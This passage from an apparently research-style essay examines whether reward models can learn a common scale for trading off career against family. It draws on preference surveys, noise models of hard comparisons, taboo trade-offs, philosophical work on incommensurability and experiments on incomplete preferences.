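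More recent experiments measured how much the scores themselves vary between models. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. For the preferred answers in a benchmark, the median variance of the ten scores was 3.8 for chat and 5.1 for safety, so the scores for one answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports variances between 3 and 14, also for ten models trained on the same data. The two set-ups are so similar that the results should probably not count as independent evidence.

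These figures could overstate the problem because they include any constant that a model adds to every answer. Both works therefore also examine the difference in score between the preferred and the rejected answer, which cancels such a constant. But when both answers are about family, the difference also cancels any constant that the model adds to all family answers. The variance of single scores therefore includes the gap between domains along with harmless constants, while the variance of differences within a prompt excludes both.

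To isolate the gap, researchers could subtract each model's average score for a fixed set of family answers from its average for a fixed set of career answers. Any constant that the model adds to every score would cancel, and the spread of the differences across models would show how much the gap depends on the random start. None of these three studies reports such a figure. There also appears to be no published experiment in which researchers trained reward models only on single-domain comparisons and then checked the gap against trade-offs that people made themselves.

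Close agreement between reward models would not establish the size of the gap between domains either. *Helping or Herding?* found that models with the same pretraining seed agreed with each other considerably more than models with different seeds. Ten reward models built on one backbone could all inherit the same gap from it, and a developer who looked only at the spread of their scores would think the gap was well established.

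## What happens when people are asked to compare across domains

If people answered enough questions comparing careers with families, developers would not have to guess at the gap between them. Economists have asked thousands of people questions like these, and most people answer them. The answers place family near the top, but estimates of how much of one domain people would trade for another depend heavily on how researchers ask and what they assume about respondents' mistakes. People also find some trade-offs so offensive that they refuse to consider them.

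### A million choices between parts of life

For *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million choices from 3,358 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The survey divided life into 126 aspects, such as physical health or the happiness of one's family. People first rated how each aspect of their life had been over the past year, from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes to those ratings, such as raising their family's happiness by 4 points, from 58 to 62, or raising their sense of purpose by 6 points. In about half the questions, both aspects got worse, and people picked the loss they minded less. The main estimates use 574,282 answers from the 896 people who completed nine rounds of the survey, about 640 answers each.

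The design keeps the comparison graph connected. People rated three aspects at a time and then compared each pair twice, with the sizes of the changes drawn at random. The computer shuffled the aspects into different triples for different people, so the triples overlap. Sixteen aspects, which the researchers call "kingpins" in their *Web Appendix for “What Do People Want?”* (2026), came up in every round. They include the happiness of one's family, physical health and being able to support one's family financially. Nobody directly compared two aspects from different rounds, but some people compared each of them with the kingpins, so a short chain of comparisons links any two aspects.

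The most valued aspect by far was "your children's health". Among parents, one point of it was worth about 67 points of an average aspect. One point of life satisfaction, which many governments use to track well-being, was worth only about two. If these rates held for such large changes, a parent would give up roughly 33 points of life satisfaction for one point of a child's health. The ten most valued aspects, which Benjamin and colleagues list in slides on the study (2024), all concern family or loved ones. A partner's health comes second, and the health of parents and siblings third.

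The researchers also grouped aspects with similar wording, using a program that compares texts. These are the average values of one point in some of the groups, where 1 is the value for an average aspect:

| Group | Value of one point |
|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

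A point of family well-being was thus worth about one and a half points of financial security, or four points of sleep. When the researchers sorted the aspects by hand into fifteen groups, family came first and work twelfth in the version on their slides. The work group has only three aspects, and much of what people get from a job, such as money and freedom from worry about bills, falls under the financial group, which came third. Work's low rank therefore does not show that careers hardly matter.

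### How the size of a change helps

Benjamin and colleagues get around much of the problem of unequal noise between domains by varying the number of points on offer. They assume that a person compares the two changes by multiplying the size of each by the value of one point, with some error:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left[\frac{\ln(M_A/M_B) + \ln(\Delta_A/\Delta_B)}{\sigma_i}\right]$$

M_A is the value of one point of aspect A to this person, Δ_A is the number of points on offer, and σ_i is the noise in person i's answers. The function Φ, which comes from the normal distribution, turns the value in brackets into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%.

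Suppose a person is equally likely to choose 1 point of family happiness or 4 points of sleep. Then the bracket is zero, so a point of family happiness is worth four points of sleep, no matter how noisy the person's answers are. This is the same idea as varying the salary that comes with a promotion until people are evenly split.

The method works less well for the most extreme values. The changes ranged from 1 to 8 points, so the most lopsided question compared 1 point with 8. If a child's health is worth 67 times as much as an average aspect, then 1 point of the child's health is still worth more than eight times as much as 8 points of the average aspect. No single question comparing the two would bring a typical parent close to an even split. The figure of 67 therefore depends on chains of comparisons through aspects of intermediate value (two steps of 8 to 1 reach 64 to 1) and on the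 assumed distribution of people's errors.

It also depends on people responding to the size of an offer as strongly as the formula assumes. If they responded only half as strongly, so that doubling an offer made it only 1.4 times as attractive, the estimated logarithms would all be twice their true values, and a true ratio of about 8 to 1 would come out as 67 to 1. Some neglect of size is plausible, since few people have a clear idea of how 3 points of family happiness differ from 5.

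Uneven noise would cause the opposite error. The model lets noise vary between people, but not between pairs of aspects for the same person. Suppose one aspect is really worth 20 times as much as another, but people find the two hard to compare, so their noise is 2 instead of the model's 1. When both changes are the same size, 93% of answers favour the more valuable aspect. With a noise of 1, that percentage implies a ratio of only 4.5 to 1. The random sizes would help to reveal the extra noise, because answers about this pair would depend less on the sizes of the changes, but the model has no separate noise parameter for each pair.

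### What a point means

Benjamin and colleagues compare the problem of units to asking whether people value watermelons more than grapes. The answer may depend on whether we measure fruit by the piece or by the pound. Money provides a common unit for things people buy, but family relationships have no such unit. The researchers therefore use each respondent's own 0–100 scale and rely on people to treat a point as a similar amount in every area of life.

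As a check, they measured the aspects in standard deviations instead, so that one unit reflects how much people's ratings of that aspect differ. The order of the aspects hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.992, but exchange rates can change a lot even when the order stays the same. If ratings of family happiness are twice as spread out as ratings of sleep, switching to standard deviations doubles the exchange rate between them.

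The survey provides the exchange rate between domains, but an assistant would also have to estimate how many points a real event adds or takes away. Suppose a promotion adds 5 points of financial security, which is worth 13.5 units at the group averages. If the longer hours lower family well-being by 4 points, that is a loss of 16.7 units, and the person should keep the old job. If they lower it by only 3 points, the loss is 12.5 units, and the promotion is better.

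The rates apply only to small changes from where a person now stands. For many aspects, people who already rated their lives highly cared less about a further point. People with similar backgrounds also disagreed widely, and age, income, education and gender predicted few differences. A rate for the average respondent could therefore be badly wrong for the person an assistant is working for, even if the assistant knew that person's age and income. The sample also had a larger share of graduates and a smaller share of high earners than the American population.

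### Saying and doing

The choices had no consequences, and people may have wanted to look like good parents. To measure this, the researchers asked people whether someone might play down how much they want each aspect because wanting it would make them look bad. Children's health was at one end of the scale, and having a higher income than other people was at the other. Aspects that were more embarrassing to want had lower estimated values.

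This measure of embarrassment explained only 15% of the variation in the logarithms of the values, and correcting for it left the order mostly intact, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the correction is large for exchange rates, since the predicted difference between the two ends of the embarrassment scale is 2.69 in logarithms, a factor of about 15. Some of that difference may be real, because people may be embarrassed to want certain things that few people value. Benjamin and colleagues therefore also offer a range of estimates, from ones that take the answers at face value to ones that probably correct too much. They conclude that people value family, money and health most, but "not necessarily in this order", which leaves the exchange rate between family and money uncertain too.

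Some evidence supports the use of hypothetical questions. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment on beef steaks in which people overstated how much they would pay in total, but not how much extra they would pay for better quality. An exchange rate is more like the extra amount than the total. But people buy steaks often, and hardly anyone has practice trading points of a child's health.

People's answers to simpler questions agreed well with the estimates. Ratings of how important each aspect is had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of its estimated value. The correlation rose to 0.93 when the question asked how much people would give up to get more of the aspect. This evidence is only partly independent, because the ratings came from the same pool of people, whose wish to look good could have affected both sets of answers. We also can't read importance ratings as amounts, because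 each extra standard unit of rating on the question about giving things up went with a value about 7.5 times as high.

### An earlier survey with words instead of numbers

An earlier survey found a similar order but very different sizes. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2014) analysed the choices of 4,608 Americans. Each question described two options that differed in two to six aspects, with one option "slightly", "somewhat" or "much" higher on each. Of more than a hundred personal aspects, the well-being of oneself and one's family ranked first, the happiness of one's family second, health third and life satisfaction eleventh.

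In the earlier survey, however, the top aspect counted only about one and a half times as much as life satisfaction, while in the later survey the top family aspects counted at least five times as much. Several differences in design could explain the gap. The earlier survey did not ask people for their current ratings, it let them decide what "much higher" means for each aspect, and its main analysis assumed that everyone has the same preferences.

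The earlier data also show that people sometimes pay little attention to the size of a difference. "Slightly higher" had an estimated three-quarters of the effect of "much higher" on people's choices. If people responded similarly to the numbers in the later survey, its largest exchange rates are too large. Together, the two surveys are good evidence that most people put family above most other aspects of life, but weak evidence about how far above.

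### Choosing between whole lives

Taking a promotion changes many parts of a person's life at once, and questions about only two aspects don't capture this. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between complete life stories, each a few paragraphs long, that covered work, family, friendships, hobbies and death. They started from 28 stories and randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They analyzed 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, who answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

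People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time. Two different people agreed only 61% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues explain both figures with a model in which people answer at random 30% of the time and otherwise follow their true preferences. In an average pair, 80% of people truly prefer one life over the other, but random answers reduce the observed majority to 71%. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the observed 71% would give a difference of 0.9 units, while the true 80% corresponds to 1.4.

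The 28 stories do not give an exchange rate between career and family, because each one mixes the two with everything else and there are too few to separate their effects. People's choices did respond clearly to income, length of life and hardship at work, so people were willing to weigh these against one another within a story.

The same work also tested GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. It made the same choice as a random person about two-thirds of the time, more often than another person did. When it answered without reasoning first, the values it placed on the 28 stories closely matched people's, although the results of the human survey were not yet public. Pretrained language models may therefore contain information about how people weigh different parts of life, and the reward models that developers build from them could inherit some of it. But GPT-5.4's bias towards one position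 on the screen was about five times as strong as people's, and in the opposite direction. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices slightly better but was further off on the value of a longer life.

### Why distant comparisons are noisier

Xing's example of two jobs and a family outcome showed that the Bradley-Terry model can get an order wrong if people find comparisons across domains harder than comparisons within them. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give a reason to expect this. They argue that a comparison is hard when the options differ in many ways that pull in opposite directions. Reliability depends on this ratio:

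$$\frac{|U(x) - U(y)|}{\sum_k |\beta_k (x_k - y_k)|}$$

The numerator is the difference in total value between options x and y. The denominator, their dissimilarity, adds up the sizes of the differences on every feature k, each multiplied by its weight β_k, so gains and losses don't cancel. If one option is at least as good on every feature, the ratio is 1 and the choice is easy. If large gains almost offset large losses, the ratio is close to 0 and people choose nearly at random.

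Shubatt and Yang tested the idea in three settings. In the first, people chose phone plans for an imaginary customer with known needs and earned more if they picked the cheaper plan, so each question had a right answer. In the second, people chose between payments at different dates. The third used existing data on more than a million choices between lotteries. Some questions came up twice, which showed how often people contradicted themselves.

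Across the three settings, contradictions were 15 percentage points more common for the hardest trade-offs than for the easiest. The rate rose from about 5% to at least 20% for phone plans and delayed payments, and from 16% to nearly 30% for lotteries. People also took longer over the hard questions and felt less sure of their answers. The pattern remained among questions with the same difference in value between the options, so near-equal value alone does not explain it.

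A Bradley-Terry model reads the extra noise as a smaller difference in reward. Suppose the share of people who choose the better option rises in a straight line from 50% at a ratio of 0 to 95% at a ratio of 1. Running the company is better than the promotion by 2 units of pay and worse by 1 unit of free time, so it is 1 unit better overall. Weekly family contact brings 6 units of family benefits, and the promotion brings 4 units of career benefits:

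| Question | True difference | Dissimilarity | Share choosing the better option | Difference in the Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the company or the promotion | 1 | 3 | 65% | 0.62 |
| Weekly contact or the promotion | 2 | 10 | 59% | 0.36 |

The true difference is twice as large in the second row, but the fitted difference is much smaller. The fit therefore puts running the company 0.26 units above weekly contact, although weekly contact is actually 1 unit better. Asking people to choose directly between the two would expose the mistake, because in Shubatt and Yang's model most people still choose the better option, however hard the comparison is.

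The survey by Benjamin and colleagues avoids part of this problem. Each option changes only one aspect, so Shubatt and Yang's ratio depends only on how many times more valuable one change is than the other. Choosing between changes worth 2 and 1 is exactly as hard as choosing between changes worth 20 and 10, since the ratio is one-third in both cases. Benjamin and colleagues use logarithms, which differ by the same amount in both questions. A Bradley-Terry model based on the unlogged values would predict 73% agreement on the first question and nearly 100% on the second, because the differences are 1 and 10.

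These results may not carry over to life domains. Phone plans, lotteries and delayed payments can all be valued in money, and nobody had to weigh a parent against a job. Comparisons between life domains could be harder, because people may not know how much weight they give each domain. The formula also assumes that every option has a value on one scale. If some options don't, people's answers might look just as noisy, and the noise alone would not show why.

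### Asking for an amount

Researchers could instead ask people how much extra salary would make up for losing weekly contact with their family. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts that when people work through a list of amounts and find the comparison hard, their answers drift towards the middle of the list. If the list ran up to 50,000 instead of 20,000, the apparent value of family contact would rise, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

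In their experiments, how people ranked lotteries depended on the unit they used to value them. People chose between lotteries such as a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50, and most preferred the safer one. But when they stated what each lottery was worth in money, they valued the riskier ones more highly on average. When they instead stated what chance of winning $24 would be just as good, the safer lotteries came out ahead again. If the same is true of family contact, researchers who measure it in salary could get a different exchange rate from those who measure salary in family visits. Direct choices are noisy, but in this model they do not have the bias that comes from the choice of unit.

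### Trade-offs that people reject

In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, people could skip a choice by ticking a box labelled "This decision does not make sense". They then picked a reason from a list that the researchers had drawn up from earlier respondents' comments. The reasons included that an aspect did not apply to their life, that one aspect could not change without the other, and that they were indifferent. The list did not include finding the comparison impossible or wrong, though people could write this in themselves. People probably object less to comparing small changes on a rating scale than to being asked bluntly what a child's health is worth.

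People do object to blunt questions. Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock argue in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997) that people apply different rules to different relationships. Prices are normal between a buyer and a seller, but not between a parent and a child. A taboo trade-off puts a price on something that people believe should not have one. A tragic trade-off is between two such things, like the lives of two patients.

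Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested reactions to taboo and tragic trade-offs in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. In the taboo version, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, the administrator had to choose between two sick children. The researchers also varied the administrator's decision and whether it was quick and easy or slow and difficult.

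Participants were angry when the administrator chose the hospital's other needs over the boy. Even an administrator who saved the boy made a worse impression after thinking for a long time, although in the tragic version taking longer improved the impression. People therefore have a reason to answer taboo questions quickly and without showing doubt, particularly if they think someone will see their answers.

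Later experiments support the distinction. In *Taboos and Conflicts in Decision Making*, Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) found that taboo trade-offs upset people but were easier than ordinary ones, while tragic trade-offs were both upsetting and difficult. This is a problem for methods that use response times to measure the strength of a preference, because a fast answer may come from a rule such as "never put money before family" rather than from weighing the two. If everyone follows the rule, the answers are unanimous and the best-fitting gap between the two options is infinite.

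In "Protected Values" (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use that term for values that people refuse to trade. Someone with a protected value against destroying forests says that no benefit could justify destroying them. Such people also tend to see a small violation as just as bad as a large one, so varying the sizes would not work, because they would give the same answers for 1 point as for 8. A model that assumes people respond to size would then produce an enormous exchange rate. The figure of 67 for children's health may partly reflect parents who always chose their child, whatever the numbers were.

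Offering more money can even make people less willing to trade. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and Palestinians. Among those who saw the concessions as a matter of sacred principle, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence. A developer who keeps raising the salary until responses split evenly assumes that more money always makes an offer more attractive, which may be false for such people.

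These refusals are often less absolute than they sound. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that many people gave up an absolute rule after trying to think of exceptions to it. People were also more willing to accept harm to a protected value when the harm was small or unlikely. In daily life, people take dangerous jobs for higher pay and move away from their parents for work. Abdel Haq and colleagues warn that exchange rates are hard to infer from such behaviour, because dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways and the people who take them are not typical. But the behaviour does show that people make these trades, even if they would object to a question that stated the terms.

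Most conflicts between career and family are probably not taboo. Few people would be shocked by a parent who thinks carefully about whether to accept a job with longer hours. People are more likely to be outraged when asked whether they would miss a dying parent's last days for a specific sum of money. The wording of a question can therefore determine whether people weigh the two sides or follow a rule.

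The way developers record refusals can also change the estimated gap between two options. Suppose 100 people face a choice between a promotion and weekly family contact. Thirty choose the promotion, thirty choose family contact, and forty refuse because they would never put a job before their family. If developers drop the refusals, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips that people could not compare, the remaining answers are evenly split and the estimated gap is zero. If they count the refusals as choices for family, 70% favour family contact and the gap is 0.85 units, more than enough to change how the assistant in the earlier example fills a free evening.

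## Whether there is a common scale to find

The forty people who refused to choose between a promotion and weekly family contact may have had a preference they did not want to state, or they may have had none. If they had none, no way of recording their refusals would give the right gap between the two options, because no right gap exists. Reward modeling relies on the assumption that every outcome has a place on one scale, which developers can find with enough data. Philosophers and decision theorists have disputed this assumption since at least the 1950s, and economists have tried to test it.

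### Ranking without a common unit

Values are incommensurable if they have no common unit of measurement. Two options are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation holds between them. Writers often conflate the two ideas. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says philosophers have used "incommensurability" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. We can more plainly call such options "unranked", which leaves open whether some other positive relation holds between them.

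People can rank options without a common unit. Andersson and Hsieh mention someone who finds oatmeal clearly better than cereal but cannot say how much better. Almost everyone would put a last visit to a dying parent ahead of a nicer office, though nobody has a unit that measures both.

A person can even have a complete ranking without an exchange rate, so incommensurable values do not entail incomparable options. Someone who always chooses the option with more family contact, and considers salary only when contact is equal, can rank every combination of the two, but no pay rise would make up for a single lost visit. The philosopher James Griffin called this pattern "trumping". Luce and Tukey's method would fail here because it assumes that no improvement is infinitely better than another.

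Developers can learn a person's full ranking by asking enough questions, provided the person can rank every pair. When the person has no ranking for a pair, they will still choose an option if required to, but the choice doesn't reveal a ranking.

Whether people can rank two options also depends on the respect in which they compare them, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Two careers may be easy to rank for financial security but impossible to rank for sense of purpose. If the survey question is only which career is "better", one annotator may judge by financial security and another by purpose.

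### Two careers and a small pay rise

The best-known argument that some options are unranked uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly better-paid version of the legal career would have to be better than the musical career. This seems wrong to many people. The extra pay improves the legal career, but the choice between law and music stays as open as it was.

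Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Let A be the legal career, B the musical career and A+ the better-paid legal career:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would be better than B. So A and B are not equally good.

The first and last steps imply that A and B are unranked. The argument is older than Raz's example. According to Andersson and Hsieh, Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

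The argument is valid, so critics have to deny a premise or dispute what the conclusion means. The first and third premises are vulnerable because both depend on how the choice seems to someone considering it, and that person may miss a difference between the options.

### What the argument shows

Raz accepts the conclusion and holds that the two careers are incomparable. He supports this with another example, in which a person is indignant at being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks the indignation is justified because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have companionship at all. He does not say that companionship is worth more than the money, because that would imply that everyone who chose the money was acting against reason. On this view, some of the refusals that psychologists find in taboo trade-offs are part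 of how people value a family, rather than evasions or mistakes.

Chang objects that Raz makes incomparability depend on social conventions. On Raz's account, marriage requires believing that money and companionship are incomparable, so people outside that convention may compare them. That may be acceptable for marriage, but it is less clear which convention would stop a person from comparing law with music.

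Chang herself thinks that many unranked options are on a par, a fourth relation in which two options are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. Her main argument concerns the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It uses a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo. We could apply the same argument to the two careers by cutting the lawyer's pay in small steps until law is clearly worse than music.

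Critics such as Luke Elson answer that this resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, comparability might disappear somewhere along the series even though no single step seems to remove it. The distinction between parity and incomparability matters for how people may choose, since Chang thinks that reason can justify a choice between options on a par but not between incomparable ones. The two are hard to tell apart from choices alone, because in both cases a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice.

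John Broome explains the same cases by vagueness. Some people are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and for some it is neither true nor false that they are bald. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. It might then be neither true nor false that law is better than music, and a small pay rise need not change that. Espinoza (2008) points out in *The small improvement argument* that the small-improvement argument does not rule this out. This view has the advantage of needing no new relation between options, since everyone already accepts that words like "bald" are vague.

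Broome also argues that vagueness rules out unranked options. As the lawyer's pay gradually rises, law eventually becomes clearly better than music. The point at which it becomes better is surely blurred, so at some salaries it is neither true nor false that law is better. If there were unranked options at lower salaries, it would be plainly false at these blurred salaries that music is better. Broome then applies what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that music is better, and not false that law is better, then law is better. But this would make it true that law is better at salaries where it was supposed to be neither true nor false. Broome concludes that there is no unranked zone and that the whole region is blurred.

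Much depends on the collapsing principle, and Andersson and Hsieh report that several philosophers have published counterexamples to it. If the principle is false, some pairs could be unranked and others borderline. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difficulty comes from imprecision in the values themselves, not from vague words, so the imprecision would remain even for someone who knew all the facts.

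The philosophers Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue for full comparability from the way comparatives work in language. If one suitcase is not as heavy as another, the second is heavier. It would be very odd to say that neither is at least as heavy as the other. If this is a matter of logic, it holds for "good" as well as for "heavy", so of any two careers, one is at least as good as the other. The premises about law and music then cannot all be true, however plausible each seems.

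Defenders of this view have difficulty explaining why the premises seem so plausible. One explanation is vagueness, meaning that either one career is better or the two are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Another is ignorance, since people may not know enough about the careers or themselves to see which is better. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, rejects the ignorance explanation with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in occupied France had to decide whether to join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Even if he could have predicted exactly how much he would help the war effort and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would have remained hard. Wang adds that most philosophers in the field agree.

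A developer would expect different things from more data under each of these positions. If people are ignorant, better information and more careful questions should bring their answers closer to one exchange rate. If the values are unranked or vague, people's answers may narrow the rate to a range but no further. The argument from language also provides less than a reward model needs, because it yields a ranking, and a ranking need not have a common unit.

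### A range of exchange rates

Economists have a standard way to describe preferences that leave some pairs unranked. In a model that Robert Aumann proposed in 1962, which Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, explain, a person has a set U of scoring rules instead of one. In the simplest case, without risk, the person ranks A at least as high as B only if every rule agrees:

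$$A \succeq B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(A) \ge u(B) \;\text{ for every } u \in U$$

In the case of a job that would end weekly family contact, each rule could be an exchange rate. Imagine a person who accepts any rate at which weekly contact is worth between 10,000 and 20,000 a year in salary:

| Extra salary in the new job | Net gain if contact is worth 10,000 | Net gain if contact is worth 20,000 | Ranking |
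|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −5,000 | −15,000 | Keep the old job |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | −5,000 | Unranked |
| 16,000 | 6,000 | −4,000 | Unranked |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | Take the new job |

The second and third rows reproduce the small-improvement argument. The job with 16,000 extra is better than the one with 15,000 extra, but neither is better or worse than keeping the contact. The person still has definite preferences about very good and very bad offers, and a developer could in principle learn where the range between them starts and ends. A single rate, such as 15,000, would hide how wide that range is.

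### The argument as a test on data

Developers can check the small-improvement argument's prediction against people's choices. Suppose people split evenly between the legal and the musical career, and 95% choose the better-paid legal career over the ordinary one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the even split means law and music have the same reward, so 95% should also choose the better-paid legal career over music. If only 55% do, no single set of rewards can reproduce all three results.

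The loop test from Xing's work gives the same result. The log-odds are 2.9 for better-paid law over law, 0 for law over music, and −0.2 for music over better-paid law. They add up to 2.7 instead of zero. Forty answers to each question would be plenty to detect this difference, since the model predicts that 38 of the 40 would favor better-paid law over music, while about 22 actually would.

A program will fit the model anyway. With equal numbers of answers to the three questions, it finds this compromise:

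| Question | Observed share | Prediction from the first two answers | Best fit to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-paid law over law | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| Law over music | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Better-paid law over music | 55% | 95% | 69% |

People were evenly divided when they compared music and ordinary law directly, but the fitted rewards put music clearly above law. The question about the pay rise changed the estimated positions of the two careers.

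Before drawing a philosophical conclusion, a developer would have to rule out a simpler explanation, that people have different preferences. Half the people might strongly prefer law and the other half strongly prefer music. If the pay rise leads one in ten of the music lovers to choose law, the better-paid law career gets 55% of the choices. Everyone in this group has a complete ranking, and each person may have a precise exchange rate, so the result would show only that they do not share one. To test whether a single person has a common scale, researchers have to ask that person all three questions many times, varying them enough that the person does not just remember an earlier answer.

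### Why forced choices cannot settle the dispute

A person with a complete ranking can fail the test too, if trade-offs are noisier than simple comparisons, as in Shubatt and Yang's model. Say that law has an advantage of 4 units in pay and music an advantage of 4 units in enjoyment, so the two are exactly equal. A pay rise then adds 1 unit to law. Better-paid law beats ordinary law on pay and loses on nothing, so the choice is as easy as possible. Compared with music, it is better by 1 unit, but the differences add up to 9. On the straight-line assumption used earlier, where the better option gets from 50% to 95% of the choices, its share is

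$$50\% + 45\% \times \frac{1}{9} = 55\%$$

The noisy person therefore produces 95%, 50% and 55%, the same pattern that seemed inconsistent with a single scale. All three careers have a definite value, and the better-paid legal career is better than the musical one.

Larger pay rises do not separate the explanations either. In this example, the noisy comparison predicts that law gets 50% + 45% × x/(8 + x) of choices when its pay rises by x units. Suppose instead that people cannot rank law and music until the rise reaches a threshold, which differs from person to person. Below their threshold they pick at random, and above it they choose law 95% of the time. If the proportion who can rank the pair is x/(8 + x), law's average share follows the same formula. With a rise of 8 units, for example, half of them can rank the pair, and both explanations predict that law gets about 73% of choices.

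One person's answers could in principle be more revealing. If the share stayed at 50% as the pay rose, then jumped to 95%, that would suggest a range of pay over which the person has no ranking. But the edge of that range might move from day to day, which would turn the jump into a gradual rise. A person without a ranking might also fall back on a rule of thumb, such as taking the higher salary, and would then seem to have one.

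### Experiments that let people hold back

Economists have therefore run experiments in which participants, instead of choosing, could postpone the choice, say they were unsure, or let chance decide. Researchers do not always mean the same thing when they describe their results. In *Understanding Preference Imprecision*, Bayrak and Hey note that writers use "preference imprecision" for vagueness, incompleteness and randomness, among other things.

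In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants choosing among lotteries postpone the decision at a small cost. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay, so paying suggests they have not reached a ranking. The researchers concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real headsets, and 35% of those who could pay to defer did so at least once. People who had this option also made more consistent choices than people who had to choose.

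However, people may also find a delay attractive because they expect to learn more, expect their tastes to change, or like to keep their options open (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025, *Difficult Decisions*). Someone with a complete ranking today could pay to defer for any of these reasons.

Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, asked people to compare a lottery with a list of guaranteed amounts of money. For one lottery, which paid £35 with a 60% chance and £17 otherwise, the list ran from £17 to £35 in steps of 50 pence. For each amount, people could say they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. They then had to mark the point at which they would switch to the money, which determined what they received.

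On average, 87% of the 79 participants were unsure about some amounts, and the share ranged from 61% to 100% across lotteries. For the lottery that paid £35 or £17, the unsure zone averaged £3.73 wide and the switching point averaged just under £25. The zones did not systematically shrink with practice. People with wider zones tended to give more variable valuations when they saw the same lottery again, so their reports of being unsure had some connection with their behaviour.

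Nobody earned anything by reporting a zone accurately, so some people may have reported one because the form had a column for it. The experiment also shows that a forced answer can hide uncertainty. Everyone marked a switching point, including those who had just said they were unsure on both sides of it. If the researchers had recorded only the switching points, each person would have seemed to place a precise value on each lottery.

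Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 Americans online and offered them gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know". A program estimated their tastes from their answers, ignoring every "I don't know", and used the estimate to pick a gamble for them from a pair they had not seen. An arbitrary answer could distort the estimate, so people with no ranking had a reason to answer "I don't know".

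In this experiment, 39% of people used "I don't know" at least once, but it made up about 3% of all answers. People used it for gambles that differed widely, such as a balanced one and a very lopsided one, and said "exactly the same" for gambles that were more alike. When the researchers told a new group the exact chances, 37% still used it at least once, so doubt about the chances was not the main cause. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure of their own taste for risk. When the researchers hid some of the payments and deliberately complicated some of the descriptions, 76% used it at least once.

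The same people also answered every question in a version that forced them to choose. They reversed 14% of the preferences they had stated when they could decline to choose. Their forced choices also contained more circular patterns, in which a person picks the first gamble over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. These patterns made up 4.0% of cases, compared with 1.7% for stated strict preferences. If every reversal is a sign of a missing ranking, 98% of people had incomplete preferences. But people who rank everything and sometimes make mistakes would also reverse themselves, and Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they cannot distinguish the two explanations with their data. Reversals were most common on the questions that other people had answered with "I don't know", which fits both explanations, because people also make more mistakes on hard comparisons.

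Indifference can also make comparison data hard to interpret. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 lists of gift cards. Of the 100 people whose choices came close to a consistent ranking, 83% were indifferent between at least two items. If they had been allowed only one item from each list, an even split between two cards they liked equally might have looked like conflict or noise.

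Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, and Halevy and colleagues studied people who let chance decide. This choice is also ambiguous, because an indifferent person does not mind randomising and a cautious person may use it as a hedge. Cettolin and Riedl asked participants to bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with unknown contents, and measured whether they would pay to randomise. About half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts.

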